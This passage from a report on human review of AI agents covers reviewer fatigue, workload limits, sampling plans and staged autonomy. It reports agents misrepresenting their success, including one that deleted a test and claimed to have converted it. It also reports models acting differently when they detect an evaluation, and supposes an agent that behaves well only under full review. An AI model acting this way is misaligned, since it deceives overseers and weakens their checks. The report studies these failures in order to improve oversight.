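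Several developers in the same interviews treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent went on to do, and most never actively followed its reasoning while it worked. Reviewing a plan can stop a bad approach before the agent acts on it, but it cannot catch an agent that later departs from a good plan. The laboratory agent that measured one fruit fly instead of the whole group, for example, could have started from a sound plan.

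### What experienced users do

Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 showed that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupt more often. This could mean that people learn which actions to check as they gain experience, or that they stop checking.

Anthropic interprets this as better-aimed attention. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But a more capable agent would need less help even from inattentive users.

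An interruption can show that someone is following an agent's work, but it doesn't necessarily show that they would notice a harmful action. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. To stop a harmful action, users would also have to notice it in time, and a command can delete a folder in less than a second.

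The other reading is that attention lapses as trust builds. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data more skeptically, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The settings Anthropic reported in August also suggest that many users weren't saving their attention for dangerous actions. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Many had written rules that let any Python command run, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. These choices may be reasonable in an isolated environment where little can go wrong, but they remove the prompts for risky commands as well as harmless ones.

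Anthropic lists other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code required approval by default when the company collected the February data, so some of the change may only reflect users finding their preferred settings. Software is unusually easy to test before release, and supervising an agent by interrupting it may work less well in fields where testing is harder.

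Comparing catch rates directly would be more informative than either trend. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers with more experience of agents resolved about as many silent defects as the others. This supports neither reading, but a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

### Whether long use erodes the skill to review

Lost skill takes longer to recover than attention, which can return after a break. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that relying on agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to review them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation. When a machine takes over routine work, its operators lose practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails in an unusual situation.

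People gain the knowledge and scepticism they need to review work by doing it themselves, gathering evidence and correcting their own mistakes. When an agent does much of the work, they get less of this practice. Experts may lose some of their skill, and beginners may never learn enough to judge the result. As agents improve, their remaining faults may also become harder to recognise, so reviewers would need more skill to catch them.

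Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make future agents harder to review. Developers often treat human approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can reward those qualities more than correctness.

The evidence for the central claim is varied and mostly indirect. One observational study looked at endoscopists' skill at a real detection task after they had used AI in colonoscopies, but such a study can't easily separate the effect of the AI from other changes over the same period. Another study recorded brain activity during essay writing and found lower connectivity in people who used a language model. They may have been doing less of the work at the time rather than losing the ability to do it. The paper also draws on older research about automation, interviews with developers,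 and personal accounts in blog posts and online forums. These show that the concern is widespread, but people are poor judges of their own skill.

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt distant from code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. This related difficulty can arise immediately, even for an expert whose skills have not declined, because they don't know the particular program. Explaining the code could help them, whereas someone who has lost the skill needs practice.

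Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Both points suggest that adapting to agents will be harder, but they don't show that people will fail to do it.

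The argument's most directly supported claim is that skill matters. The advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved silent defects more than three times as often as the beginners. To show that using agents weakens this skill, researchers would need to test the same reviewers before and after months of use and compare them with people who had kept doing the work themselves. Meanwhile, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. In the running example, an hour of such practice takes the time of ten reviews. At a catch rate of 39%, those reviews would have stopped fewer than 0.01 faults on average, so even a small lasting improvement in skill could make up for losing them.

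## How much work to give each reviewer

Giving a reviewer more items can let more harm through, even though more items get checked. Each item uses some of the reviewer's attention, which declines over a session. If most of the extra items are harmless, the reviewer may be too tired to read the dangerous one properly when it arrives.

### A model of reviewer capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. An automated monitor scores each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without review and the rest go to a person, so a lower threshold means more work for the person. Turan labelled 42 of the actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The last two groups, 83 in all, count as dangerous.

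The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends on the load, which is the number of reviews the person has done so far:

r(load) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, load − capacity))

Capacity is the number of reviews a person can do before reliability starts to fall. The slope is how much reliability falls with each further review, and r_min is the lowest it can go. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of stopping one drops to 90% at the 30th review and 50% at the 50th, and it stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

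Dangerous actions can get through because the monitor never sends them to the reviewer or because a tired reviewer approves them. Sending more actions reduces the monitor's misses and adds to the reviewer's. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of actions to send that let the least danger through:

| Capacity | Best share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is sent |
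|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through when the reviewer sees everything, and about 35 when the reviewer sees 64%. Without fatigue, the best policy for the same monitor was to send the reviewer almost everything, because Turan counted letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

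The formula also gives a rough test of whether an item is worth sending to a reviewer. Suppose the queue already runs past the 65th review, and someone adds an item at the front. Every later item moves back one place, which slightly lowers the chance that the reviewer will stop it if it is dangerous. Together, these small losses equal the loss from moving one item from a fresh reviewer, who would certainly stop a dangerous action, to an exhausted one, who would stop it 20% of the time. The new item is therefore worth adding only if it is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average item behind it. An item added at the end of the queue does no harm, so in this model a long queue is harmful only when routine items come ahead of dangerous ones. Anyone who can fill the queue with routine requests can also use them to wear a reviewer out.

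Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The decline in refusals among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts fits this kind of curve but doesn't establish the curve's shape. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas people in the experiments on agents missed many faults from the start.

The risk labels are also open to dispute, because they are Turan's judgments alone. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions while playing three different reviewers, the three agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. Turan labeled two thirds of the actions dangerous, compared with 1 task in 500 in the running example, so the percentages in the table don't carry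 over to ordinary work.

### Learning to defer

Turan takes the main ideas from research on learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Most early methods assumed that people don't tire, and few limited how many cases one person could receive.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each reviewer gets. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of errors within those limits. Without limits, a reviewer who was better than everyone else would get every case. The limits apply to each batch because reviewers can't save unused capacity from a quiet day for a busy one. In tests on bank-account applications with nine simulated fraud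 analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The simulation doesn't include fatigue, though, so analysts review the last case of the day as well as the first.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) takes reviewer fatigue into account. Its system, FALCON, decides whether to give a person the next case based partly on how many they have already handled. The simulated person's accuracy rises at first, peaks and then declines along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one example, it starts at 90%, reaches 100% and ends at 70%. The simulation assumes that only the cases the person handles cause fatigue, and that a night's rest removes all of it. FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the person's share of the work within set bounds.

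On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best older method, averaged over different divisions of work between person and AI. On one set, where the researchers also varied how quickly people tired, FALCON's advantage was 4 to 5 points when they tired rapidly and about 1 to 2.5 points when they hardly tired. Tracking fatigue is therefore most useful where fatigue is severe, so an organisation needs to know how quickly its own reviewers tire before it invests in such a system.

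These tests used simulated people, and every case tired them by the same amount. That is a poor assumption for agents' work, where one item may be a five-line email and the next a log that takes half an hour to read. Minutes or words measure a reviewer's load better than the number of items does.

### Inspectors, radiologists and programmers

Real reviewers' reliability seems to decline more slowly than Turan's formula implies. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. In Turan's formula, reliability falls from 100% to 20% over the same number of reviews.

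The most detailed field evidence comes from food safety. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) studied 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. They cited another 5.07% fewer when an inspection looked likely to run past their usual finishing time.

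Cleaner kitchens later in the day could produce the same pattern, so Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same business and adjusted for the time of day. Inspectors did not seem to leave the easy visits until last, since businesses later in the schedule had, if anything, slightly more violations at their previous inspection. The study has no independent count of the violations present, but inspectors need evidence to cite one, so a drop in citations is more likely to mean missed or ignored violations than fewer false citations. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measured fatigue by the time already spent inspecting and found the same decline.

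Tired inspectors may have looked less carefully, or they may have avoided citations because each one has to be written up and the owner may dispute it. A reviewer who rejects an agent's work can face a similar dispute with the colleague waiting for it, so late in a session the reviewer may notice a fault and still let it pass.

The losses add up slowly, so an inspector would cite about 12% fewer violations at the fifth inspection of the day than at the first. These inspections took about an hour each, and on most days inspectors did only one or two, so the study provides little evidence about someone who makes 80 short decisions in a day.

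Inspectors returning to a business also cited 11% fewer violations than inspectors who were new to it. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning inspectors from 2003 to 2010, before any adjustment. Moving reviewers between agents or kinds of task could help them find somewhat more problems, although reviewers of technical work also need time to learn what correct work looks like.

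Code review is closer to reading an agent's transcript. In 2006, SmartBear, which sells code-review software, published a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when a change was longer than about 200 to 400 lines or when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. SmartBear advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The study can't show how much of the drop came from worse reviewing, because nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, and long changes may be repetitive and have fewer defects per line. The limits are still a sensible starting point for people who review agents' code, mainly because they restrict the size of each item and the reading speed as well as the length of the session.

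### Paying for attention

Reviewers can also choose to put in less effort. When almost every item is fine, a careful review and a quick approval nearly always lead to the same result, so a manager who sees only results can't tell which one the reviewer did.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox: as an AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to motivate people to check it properly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends their result with a simple model. The AI makes an error with probability p. If there is an error, a reviewer who makes an effort, at a personal cost of c, finds and corrects it with probability q. A reviewer who makes no effort passes on the AI's output unchanged.

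Suppose the organisation pays a bonus for every correct result. The reviewer's effort raises the chance of a correct result by p × q, so careful work pays for the reviewer only if

bonus × p × q ≥ c

In the running example, p is 1 in 500. If q is 39%, the catch rate from *Looks Fine to Me*, and c is $4.50, the value of six minutes at $45 an hour, the bonus would have to be about $5,800. The organisation would pay it for nearly every item, because nearly all results are correct anyway. If the agent improved to 1 fault in 5,000, the bonus would rise to about $58,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that if pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Fining reviewers for missed faults would hardly be more practical, because few people would accept a job in which one lapse could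 cost them $5,800.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager may put off adopting a better AI, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option is hard to defend where faults do serious harm. An AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others is more attractive, because people know which tasks to check.

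Most reviewers earn a salary and have reasons to do the job well that this model omits, such as professional pride or concern for the people a fault would hurt, so it doesn't follow that they will all stop reading. But a manager who rewards only good outcomes gives them almost no extra reason to read carefully. The organisation has to support and reward the checking itself, by giving reviewers protected time and judging them on how well they find faults it already knows about. Keeping the load down also helps, because careful reading takes more effort when reviewers are tired, which raises c.

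### Setting a limit

A load limit caps how much review work each person does per day. *The Impact of Food Safety Inspectors' Schedules and Violations*, from NACCHO, the association of US local health departments, gives a limit of one or two inspections a day as one recommendation from Ibanez and Toffel's research. No study gives an equivalent number for reviewing agents' work, so an organisation has to start with a guess and adjust it.

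The running example has 100 hours of review a week. Ten people could each review for two hours a day and do 20 six-minute reviews, or two full-time reviewers and one half-time reviewer could do the same work at 80 reviews per full day. With Turan's curve and a capacity of 25, the average reliability over 80 reviews is 65% of a fresh reviewer's. If a fresh reviewer catches 39% of faults, the full-time arrangement would catch about 25%. It would stop two faults every four weeks, compared with about three for the ten part-time reviewers. With the food inspectors' decline of about 3% an hour, the full-time reviewers would lose only about a tenth of their catches. The true loss could be outside this range, but spreading the work is likely to help.

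A single limit on the number of items would push people to rush the long ones, so the limit should depend on the risk level and the time a proper review takes. For ten people with two hours a day each, a first version could look like this:

| Risk level | Time per review | Most per person per day | Longest wait | If items wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, such as deleting data or changing permissions | 30 minutes | 4 | 4 working hours | Pause tasks of this kind |
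| Ordinary | 6 minutes | 20 | 1 working day | Start fewer new tasks |

Each maximum fills the two hours, so someone who does two high-risk reviews has time left for ten ordinary ones. These numbers are illustrative. Reviewers should take high-risk items early in the session, as researchers advise for food inspectors, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Tweaking Food Safety Inspectors’ Schedules May Boost Safety*. Reviewers should also avoid starting a long review just before they finish for the day, when food inspectors were most lenient.

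Once there is a limit, excess work forms a queue. The ten reviewers can finish 200 ordinary items a day. If the agents send 250, the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches a full day's work after four days. Someone should track the age of the oldest item at each risk level, because the average wait can be short while a few difficult items sit untouched for weeks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that fills up faster than people can intervene as one of the failures to expect when many agents work together. A person may notice the backlog too late, so the software that starts the agents' tasks should check the queue and slow down automatically.

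Slowing down can mean starting fewer tasks, or pausing only the kinds that need review while the agents continue the rest. To avoid constant stopping and starting, the organisation can wait until the oldest item is well under the limit before returning to full speed. An item must never count as approved because it has waited too long. If managers release work without review, the records should mark it as unreviewed so that nobody later assumes it was checked.

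The slowdown matters less when people review transcripts after the agent has acted, but it still matters because an agent with a recurring fault keeps repeating it until someone reads an affected transcript.

### Whether limits cost too much

One objection to limiting each reviewer's workload is that it requires more reviewers or slower agents, and both cost money. An organisation that bought agents to save time may not accept pausing them because its reviewers have gone home.

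Ibanez and Toffel reply, based on discussions with food inspectors, that departments can often limit or even out the number of inspections per day at no extra cost, because inspectors do the same work but spread it more evenly over the week. In the running example, the ten part-time reviewers likewise take the same 100 hours as the three full-time ones. But ten people need more training than three, and some of them will have to interrupt other work.

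It also doesn't cover a limit that reduces the total number of reviews. If the organisation cuts its weekly reviews from 1,000 to 800, the reviewers will see an average of 1.6 faults instead of 2, so they will stop more faults only if their catch rate rises by more than a quarter. Less fatigue alone would not raise it that much. With Turan's formula and a capacity of 25, cutting a full-time reviewer's day from 80 reviews to 64 raises the catch rate by only about a sixth, because even an exhausted reviewer stops some faults. The food inspectors' performance declined even less. On the fifth visit of the day they still cited almost nine tenths as many violations as on the first, so cancelling that visit would lose much more than it gained. The evidence therefore supports spreading reviews across more people or days, but not doing fewer reviews.

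Pausing an agent for review is worthwhile when the expected harm from releasing its work unreviewed exceeds the harm from the delay. This will often be true for deletions and large payments. For calendar entries and other easily corrected work, the organisation would do better to leave the items out of the review queue than to pay someone to approve them without reading them.

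## Review at launch

An organisation can review a larger share of an agent's work at launch, when people know least about the agent. To do this, it can borrow reviewers from other work for the first few weeks, or give the agent fewer tasks until people have reviewed more of its work.

### The case for heavy early review

Whether a review is worth doing depends on the fault rate, which nobody knows at launch, and guesses can be far off. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, for instance, the agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. A session isn't quite the same as a task, and not every such case does harm. But at 10,000 tasks a week, an organisation that planned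 for 1 fault in 500 tasks and had 1 in 50 would face 200 faults a week instead of 20. A week or two of review would usually expose an error that large.

Early review also prevents later faults when several have the same cause. Suppose an ambiguous sentence in the agent's instructions causes a harmful fault in 1 task in 2,000, or five a week in the running example. If reviewers notice 39% of such faults, they need about 5,100 random reviews on average to catch one. At 1,000 reviews a week, that takes about five weeks, and the fault occurs about 26 times. At 2,000 a week, the same number of reviews takes half as long, and the fault occurs about 13 times.

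In general, the average number of times a fault occurs before someone catches it is

occurrences = 1 / (share of tasks reviewed × catch rate)

Halving the agent's workload therefore works as well as doubling the reviews. The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch a fault each time they see it, which is optimistic for a fault that looks like ordinary work. If people review a tenth of tasks and notice a fault only 8% of the time, as with the hardest defect in *Looks Fine to Me*, the fault would occur about 125 times before anyone caught it.

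### Harms that appear late

Even extensive early review won't find a fault that hasn't happened yet. Small errors in customer records may do no damage until another system relies on them. An agent that is harmless at 1,000 tasks a week can overload a shared service at 10,000. Other faults appear only when the agent gets an unusual input, such as a year-end correction to the accounts.

Drug approval shows how often problems emerge after a launch review. Most of the main trials behind an approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. Rare or slow harms may show only once many more people take the drug. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved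 from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted 123 later safety events: 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. These affected 71 of the products, or 32%. The median time from approval to first event was 4.2 years.

That delay includes the time doctors took to report problems and the FDA took to act, so some harms began much earlier than the dates suggest. Evidence about an agent also accumulates faster than evidence about a drug. An agent that does 10,000 tasks a week will meet a 1-in-10,000 input about once a week, while a trial with 1,000 patients would probably not include a 1-in-10,000 reaction. But high volume doesn't speed up the discovery of problems that appear only at the end of the financial year or when another system first uses the damaged records.

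Products approved on thinner evidence had more safety events later. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure of benefit, and then require further studies. In Downing and colleagues' data, safety events were 2.2 times as frequent among these products, after adjustment for other characteristics. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), at a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 32% because it includes ordinary additions to a label's warnings, which account for most of the total. Boxed warnings, communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52.

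The same study also bears on how long to keep looking. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 drugs whose studies didn't. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance may uncover more harm. Another possible explanation is that the FDA asked for these analyses when it already had doubts about a drug.

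### Why tests before release cannot replace review in use

Developers test agents before release, and a deployer can run its own trials on invented tasks. These tests catch many faults with little effort, but they cover only situations that the testers thought of. An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

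A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use. Anthropic has looked for effects of this awareness on behaviour in its audits, where a judge model scores readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. But cheema (2026) objects, in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

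Experiments that change what a model believes about the test are more informative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed two Anthropic models in an environment built to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as the newer model's is hard to attribute to noise.

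In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the evaluation's purpose wrongly.

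A test can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it will be at work, depending on what the agent infers is being tested. Because the error can go either way, a deployer can't correct for it by adding a safety margin to the test result. People have to look at what the agent does with real customers and files.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check an agent's first 1,000 tasks and find nothing wrong. The fault rate could still be well above zero. If it is p and the reviewers miss nothing, the chance of n clean reviews in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest fault rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

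(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an organisation that finds no faults in 1,000 reviews can be 95% confident that the fault rate is at most 0.3%. Lijo's figure of 352 clean checks for a threshold of 0.85% comes from the same calculation.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and urges surgeons to use it. In a dozen or so published series of keyhole operations on the appendix or gallbladder, nobody had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds still ran from 4 such injuries in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The bounds were higher for smaller series because there were fewer operations to judge from, and they don't show that those surgeons were more dangerous.

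Reviewers of agents miss some faults, so a clean review is weaker evidence than an operation without a death. If reviewers catch a share c of the faults, they find a fault in a task with probability p × c, and the bound becomes 3/(n × c). At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 1,000 clean reviews give a bound of 2.2%.

| Clean reviews | Upper bound, nothing missed | Upper bound, 39% caught | Upper bound, 13.6% caught |
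|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.7% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.22% |

If reviewers catch 13.6% of faults, even 10,000 clean reviews, which would use the whole review budget for ten weeks, could not establish that the fault rate is as low as 1 in 500. The correction for missed faults also relies on an average catch rate. If reviewers never recognise a particular kind of fault, no number of clean reviews can set an upper limit on how often it occurs.

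The bound is easy to misuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that planners who use an upper bound in later calculations to be cautious may make worse decisions, and recommends using what they already know about the risk. Suppose an organisation's previous agent had one fault in 500 perfect reviews, and its managers think the new agent is similar enough to give that record full weight. If 1,000 perfect reviews of the new agent find no faults, the combined record is one fault in 1,500 reviews, an estimated rate of 0.07%. If the managers used the bound of 0.3% to divide reviewers between agents, they would give this one more than four times the weight the estimate justifies, perhaps taking reviewers away from an agent with known faults. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of faults, the 1,000 reviews count as only about 136, and the combined estimate is 1 in 636,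 or 0.16%.

The weight given to the old agent's record is a judgment, and people who want to launch have a reason to set it high. The bound is useful for challenging their choice because it depends only on the reviews and the catch rate.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The rule of three doesn't determine when to stop reviewing everything. Factories had the same problem with goods on production lines, and in 1943 the engineer Harold Dodge published a procedure for it. The procedure was meant to limit the percentage of defective units in the accepted product to a chosen low figure (Mikami, 1956, *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*).

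*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan in which inspectors check every unit, which for an agent means every task, until they have found i in a row without a defect. They then check only a fraction f of the units. If they find a defect, they go back to checking every unit until they have another i in a row without one.

The average share of tasks that people review under this plan depends on q, the chance that a reviewed task shows no fault. Let p = 1 − q be the chance that it shows one. Any attempt at a clean run succeeds with probability q^i, so reviewers see an average of (1 − q^i)/q^i faults before they complete one. They see a fault once every 1/p reviews, which means that full review lasts for

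(1 − q^i) / (p × q^i) tasks

Sampling then continues until reviewers find a fault, after 1/p reviews on average. As they read only a fraction f of the tasks, the agent completes 1/(f × p) tasks in that time. Dividing the reviews in both phases by the tasks in both phases, and simplifying, gives

average share reviewed = f / (f + (1 − f) × q^i)

If i = 500, f = 5% and reviewers catch every fault, an agent with a fault rate of 0.2% has about 12.5% of its work reviewed in the long run. An agent with a fault rate of 1% rarely gets through 500 tasks without a fault, so people review about 89% of its work. Agents with more faults therefore get more review, and nobody has to know their fault rates in advance.

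This depends on reviewers who notice the faults:

| Fault rate | Catch rate | Chance that 500 reviews in a row look clean | Average share reviewed | Faults stopped per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100% | 37% | 12.5% | 2.5 of 20 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.7% | 89% | 89 of 100 |
| 1% | 39% | 14% | 27% | 11 of 100 |
| 1% | 13.6% | 51% | 9% | 1 of 100 |

When reviewers catch 13.6% of faults, the bad agent has about an even chance of passing on its first 500 tasks, and it ends up with less review than the good agent gets from perfect reviewers. Weak reviewers let faults through, and their clean reports also make a bad agent look ready to run with less supervision.

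Lengthening the run to about 3,700 clean reviews (500 divided by 0.136) can fix the second problem, because the bad agent would again have about 89% of its work reviewed. But the reviewers would still stop only 12 of its 100 faults, and an agent with a fault rate of 0.2% would need about 6,300 reviews on average to qualify, which is more than six weeks of the budget. Improving the reviewers is likely to take fewer resources than lengthening the run.

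Even with perfect reviewers, the plan is limited by their hours. In the running example they can review 1,000 tasks a week, so the agent can do only that many during full review. At a fault rate of 0.2%, full review lasts for about 860 tasks, or most of a week. The agent then does its full 10,000 tasks a week for about a week before reviewers find a fault in a sample and full review starts again. Over time it averages about 5,800 tasks a week, little more than half its capacity.

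Hryniewicz, who reviewed continuous sampling plans, writes that Dodge's original plan has some undesirable features and that many people, including Dodge, tried to improve it. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, changed what happens when inspectors find a defect during sampling. An organisation might similarly adjust its response to agents' errors, returning to full review after an agent deletes a database but not after it mistypes a calendar entry.

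Dodge showed that the plan limits the average fault rate of released work, but he also made an assumption about the process. As Derman and colleagues define it, each item has the same chance of being defective and no item's state affects another's. With i = 500, f = 5% and perfect reviewers, the limit is about 0.3%. Agents may break the assumption, since one bad instruction can cause a cluster of faults. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without the assumption, although a different one.

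The worst case is an agent that does 500 clean tasks under full review, then produces a fault in every task under sampling until someone checks one. If people review 1 task in 20, this takes 20 tasks on average, and 19 faults get through. That is 3.7% of the 520 tasks, about twelve times the limit for a steady process. Few agents will be this extreme, but one that can tell when its actions wait for approval could behave somewhat like this. For the same reason, the agent should not be able to tell which of its tasks people will sample.

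### Staged autonomy

Under staged autonomy, an agent gets more freedom in steps as its record grows. Similarly, in the multi-level factory inspection plans that Mikami studied, the sampling rate falls in several steps instead of dropping at once from full inspection to a small fraction. With agents, a deployer can also gradually relax limits on how many tasks they do and which actions they may take.

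The two kinds of step have different effects when the review budget is fixed. Suppose the running example's agent turns out to have a fault rate of 1%, reviewers catch 39%, and every reviewed task waits for approval before it takes effect:

| Stage | Tasks per week | Share reviewed | Faults stopped per week | Faults let through per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 25% | 4 | 36 |
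| 3 | 10,000 | 10% | 4 | 96 |

At every stage, the reviewers do 1,000 reviews a week and stop four faults a week. The first stage is safer because the agent does less, and review helps mainly by providing evidence about whether to move to the next stage. Reviewing everything in the first week and then moving to full volume regardless of the results would waste most of that evidence.

A stricter rule for moving up stops more bad agents but also holds back more good ones. If an agent must go a week with no faults caught, this bad agent passes 2% of the time, but a good one with a 0.2% fault rate passes only 46% of the time. Allowing one caught fault raises the good agent's chance to 82% and the bad agent's to 10%. With reviewers who catch 13.6% of faults, the bad agent would pass the stricter rule about a quarter of the time, so a deployer needs a rough estimate of the catch rate before picking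 a rule. A single severe fault should hold an agent back under either rule.

Many people already give agents more freedom over time without any such rule, as Claude Code users do when they switch to automatic approval. Their experience may justify that, but the number of sessions measures how long they have used the agent, not how thoroughly they have checked it for faults. Elapsed time has the same weakness, since thirty days without a complaint is poor evidence if nobody read the transcripts.

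The limits on each type of action should depend on the agent's record with that type. If an agent has a clean record on small refunds, reviewers can check a small sample of them while a person still approves large refunds and deletions. Irreversible actions are rare in Anthropic's data, so continuing to require approval for them may take little of the reviewers' time. The late drug warnings are a reason to keep some review even at the last stage. The count of clean reviews restarts when the agent gets a new model or tool.

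## Review after an update

Organisations change their agents often, and if every change led to a full launch review, reviewers would do little else. How much they can still rely on earlier reviews depends on what changed.

### What counts as an update

| Change | Example | Why earlier reviews are a weaker guide |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor replaces the underlying model | The agent may handle any task differently |
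| Prompt | A manager adds a sentence about urgent refunds | Wording meant for one kind of task can affect others |
| Tool | The agent can now send email | Reviewers have never seen it use the tool, and it may do old tasks in a new way |
| Permission | The refund limit rises from $100 to $5,000 | The same mistake costs more |
| Data source | The agent starts reading suppliers' documents | The new material may contain errors or hidden instructions |
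| Class of user | Customers as well as staff give it tasks | Requests differ from those in the reviewed sample |

After a deployer widens a permission, reviewers can concentrate on actions the agent couldn't take before. When a new group of users arrives, earlier reviews still apply to existing users. A new model is the hardest case because nobody can list the tasks it leaves unaffected.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), also counts changes to safeguards and human oversight. If someone raises the score at which an automated monitor flags a task, fewer faults reach a reviewer even though the agent has not changed.

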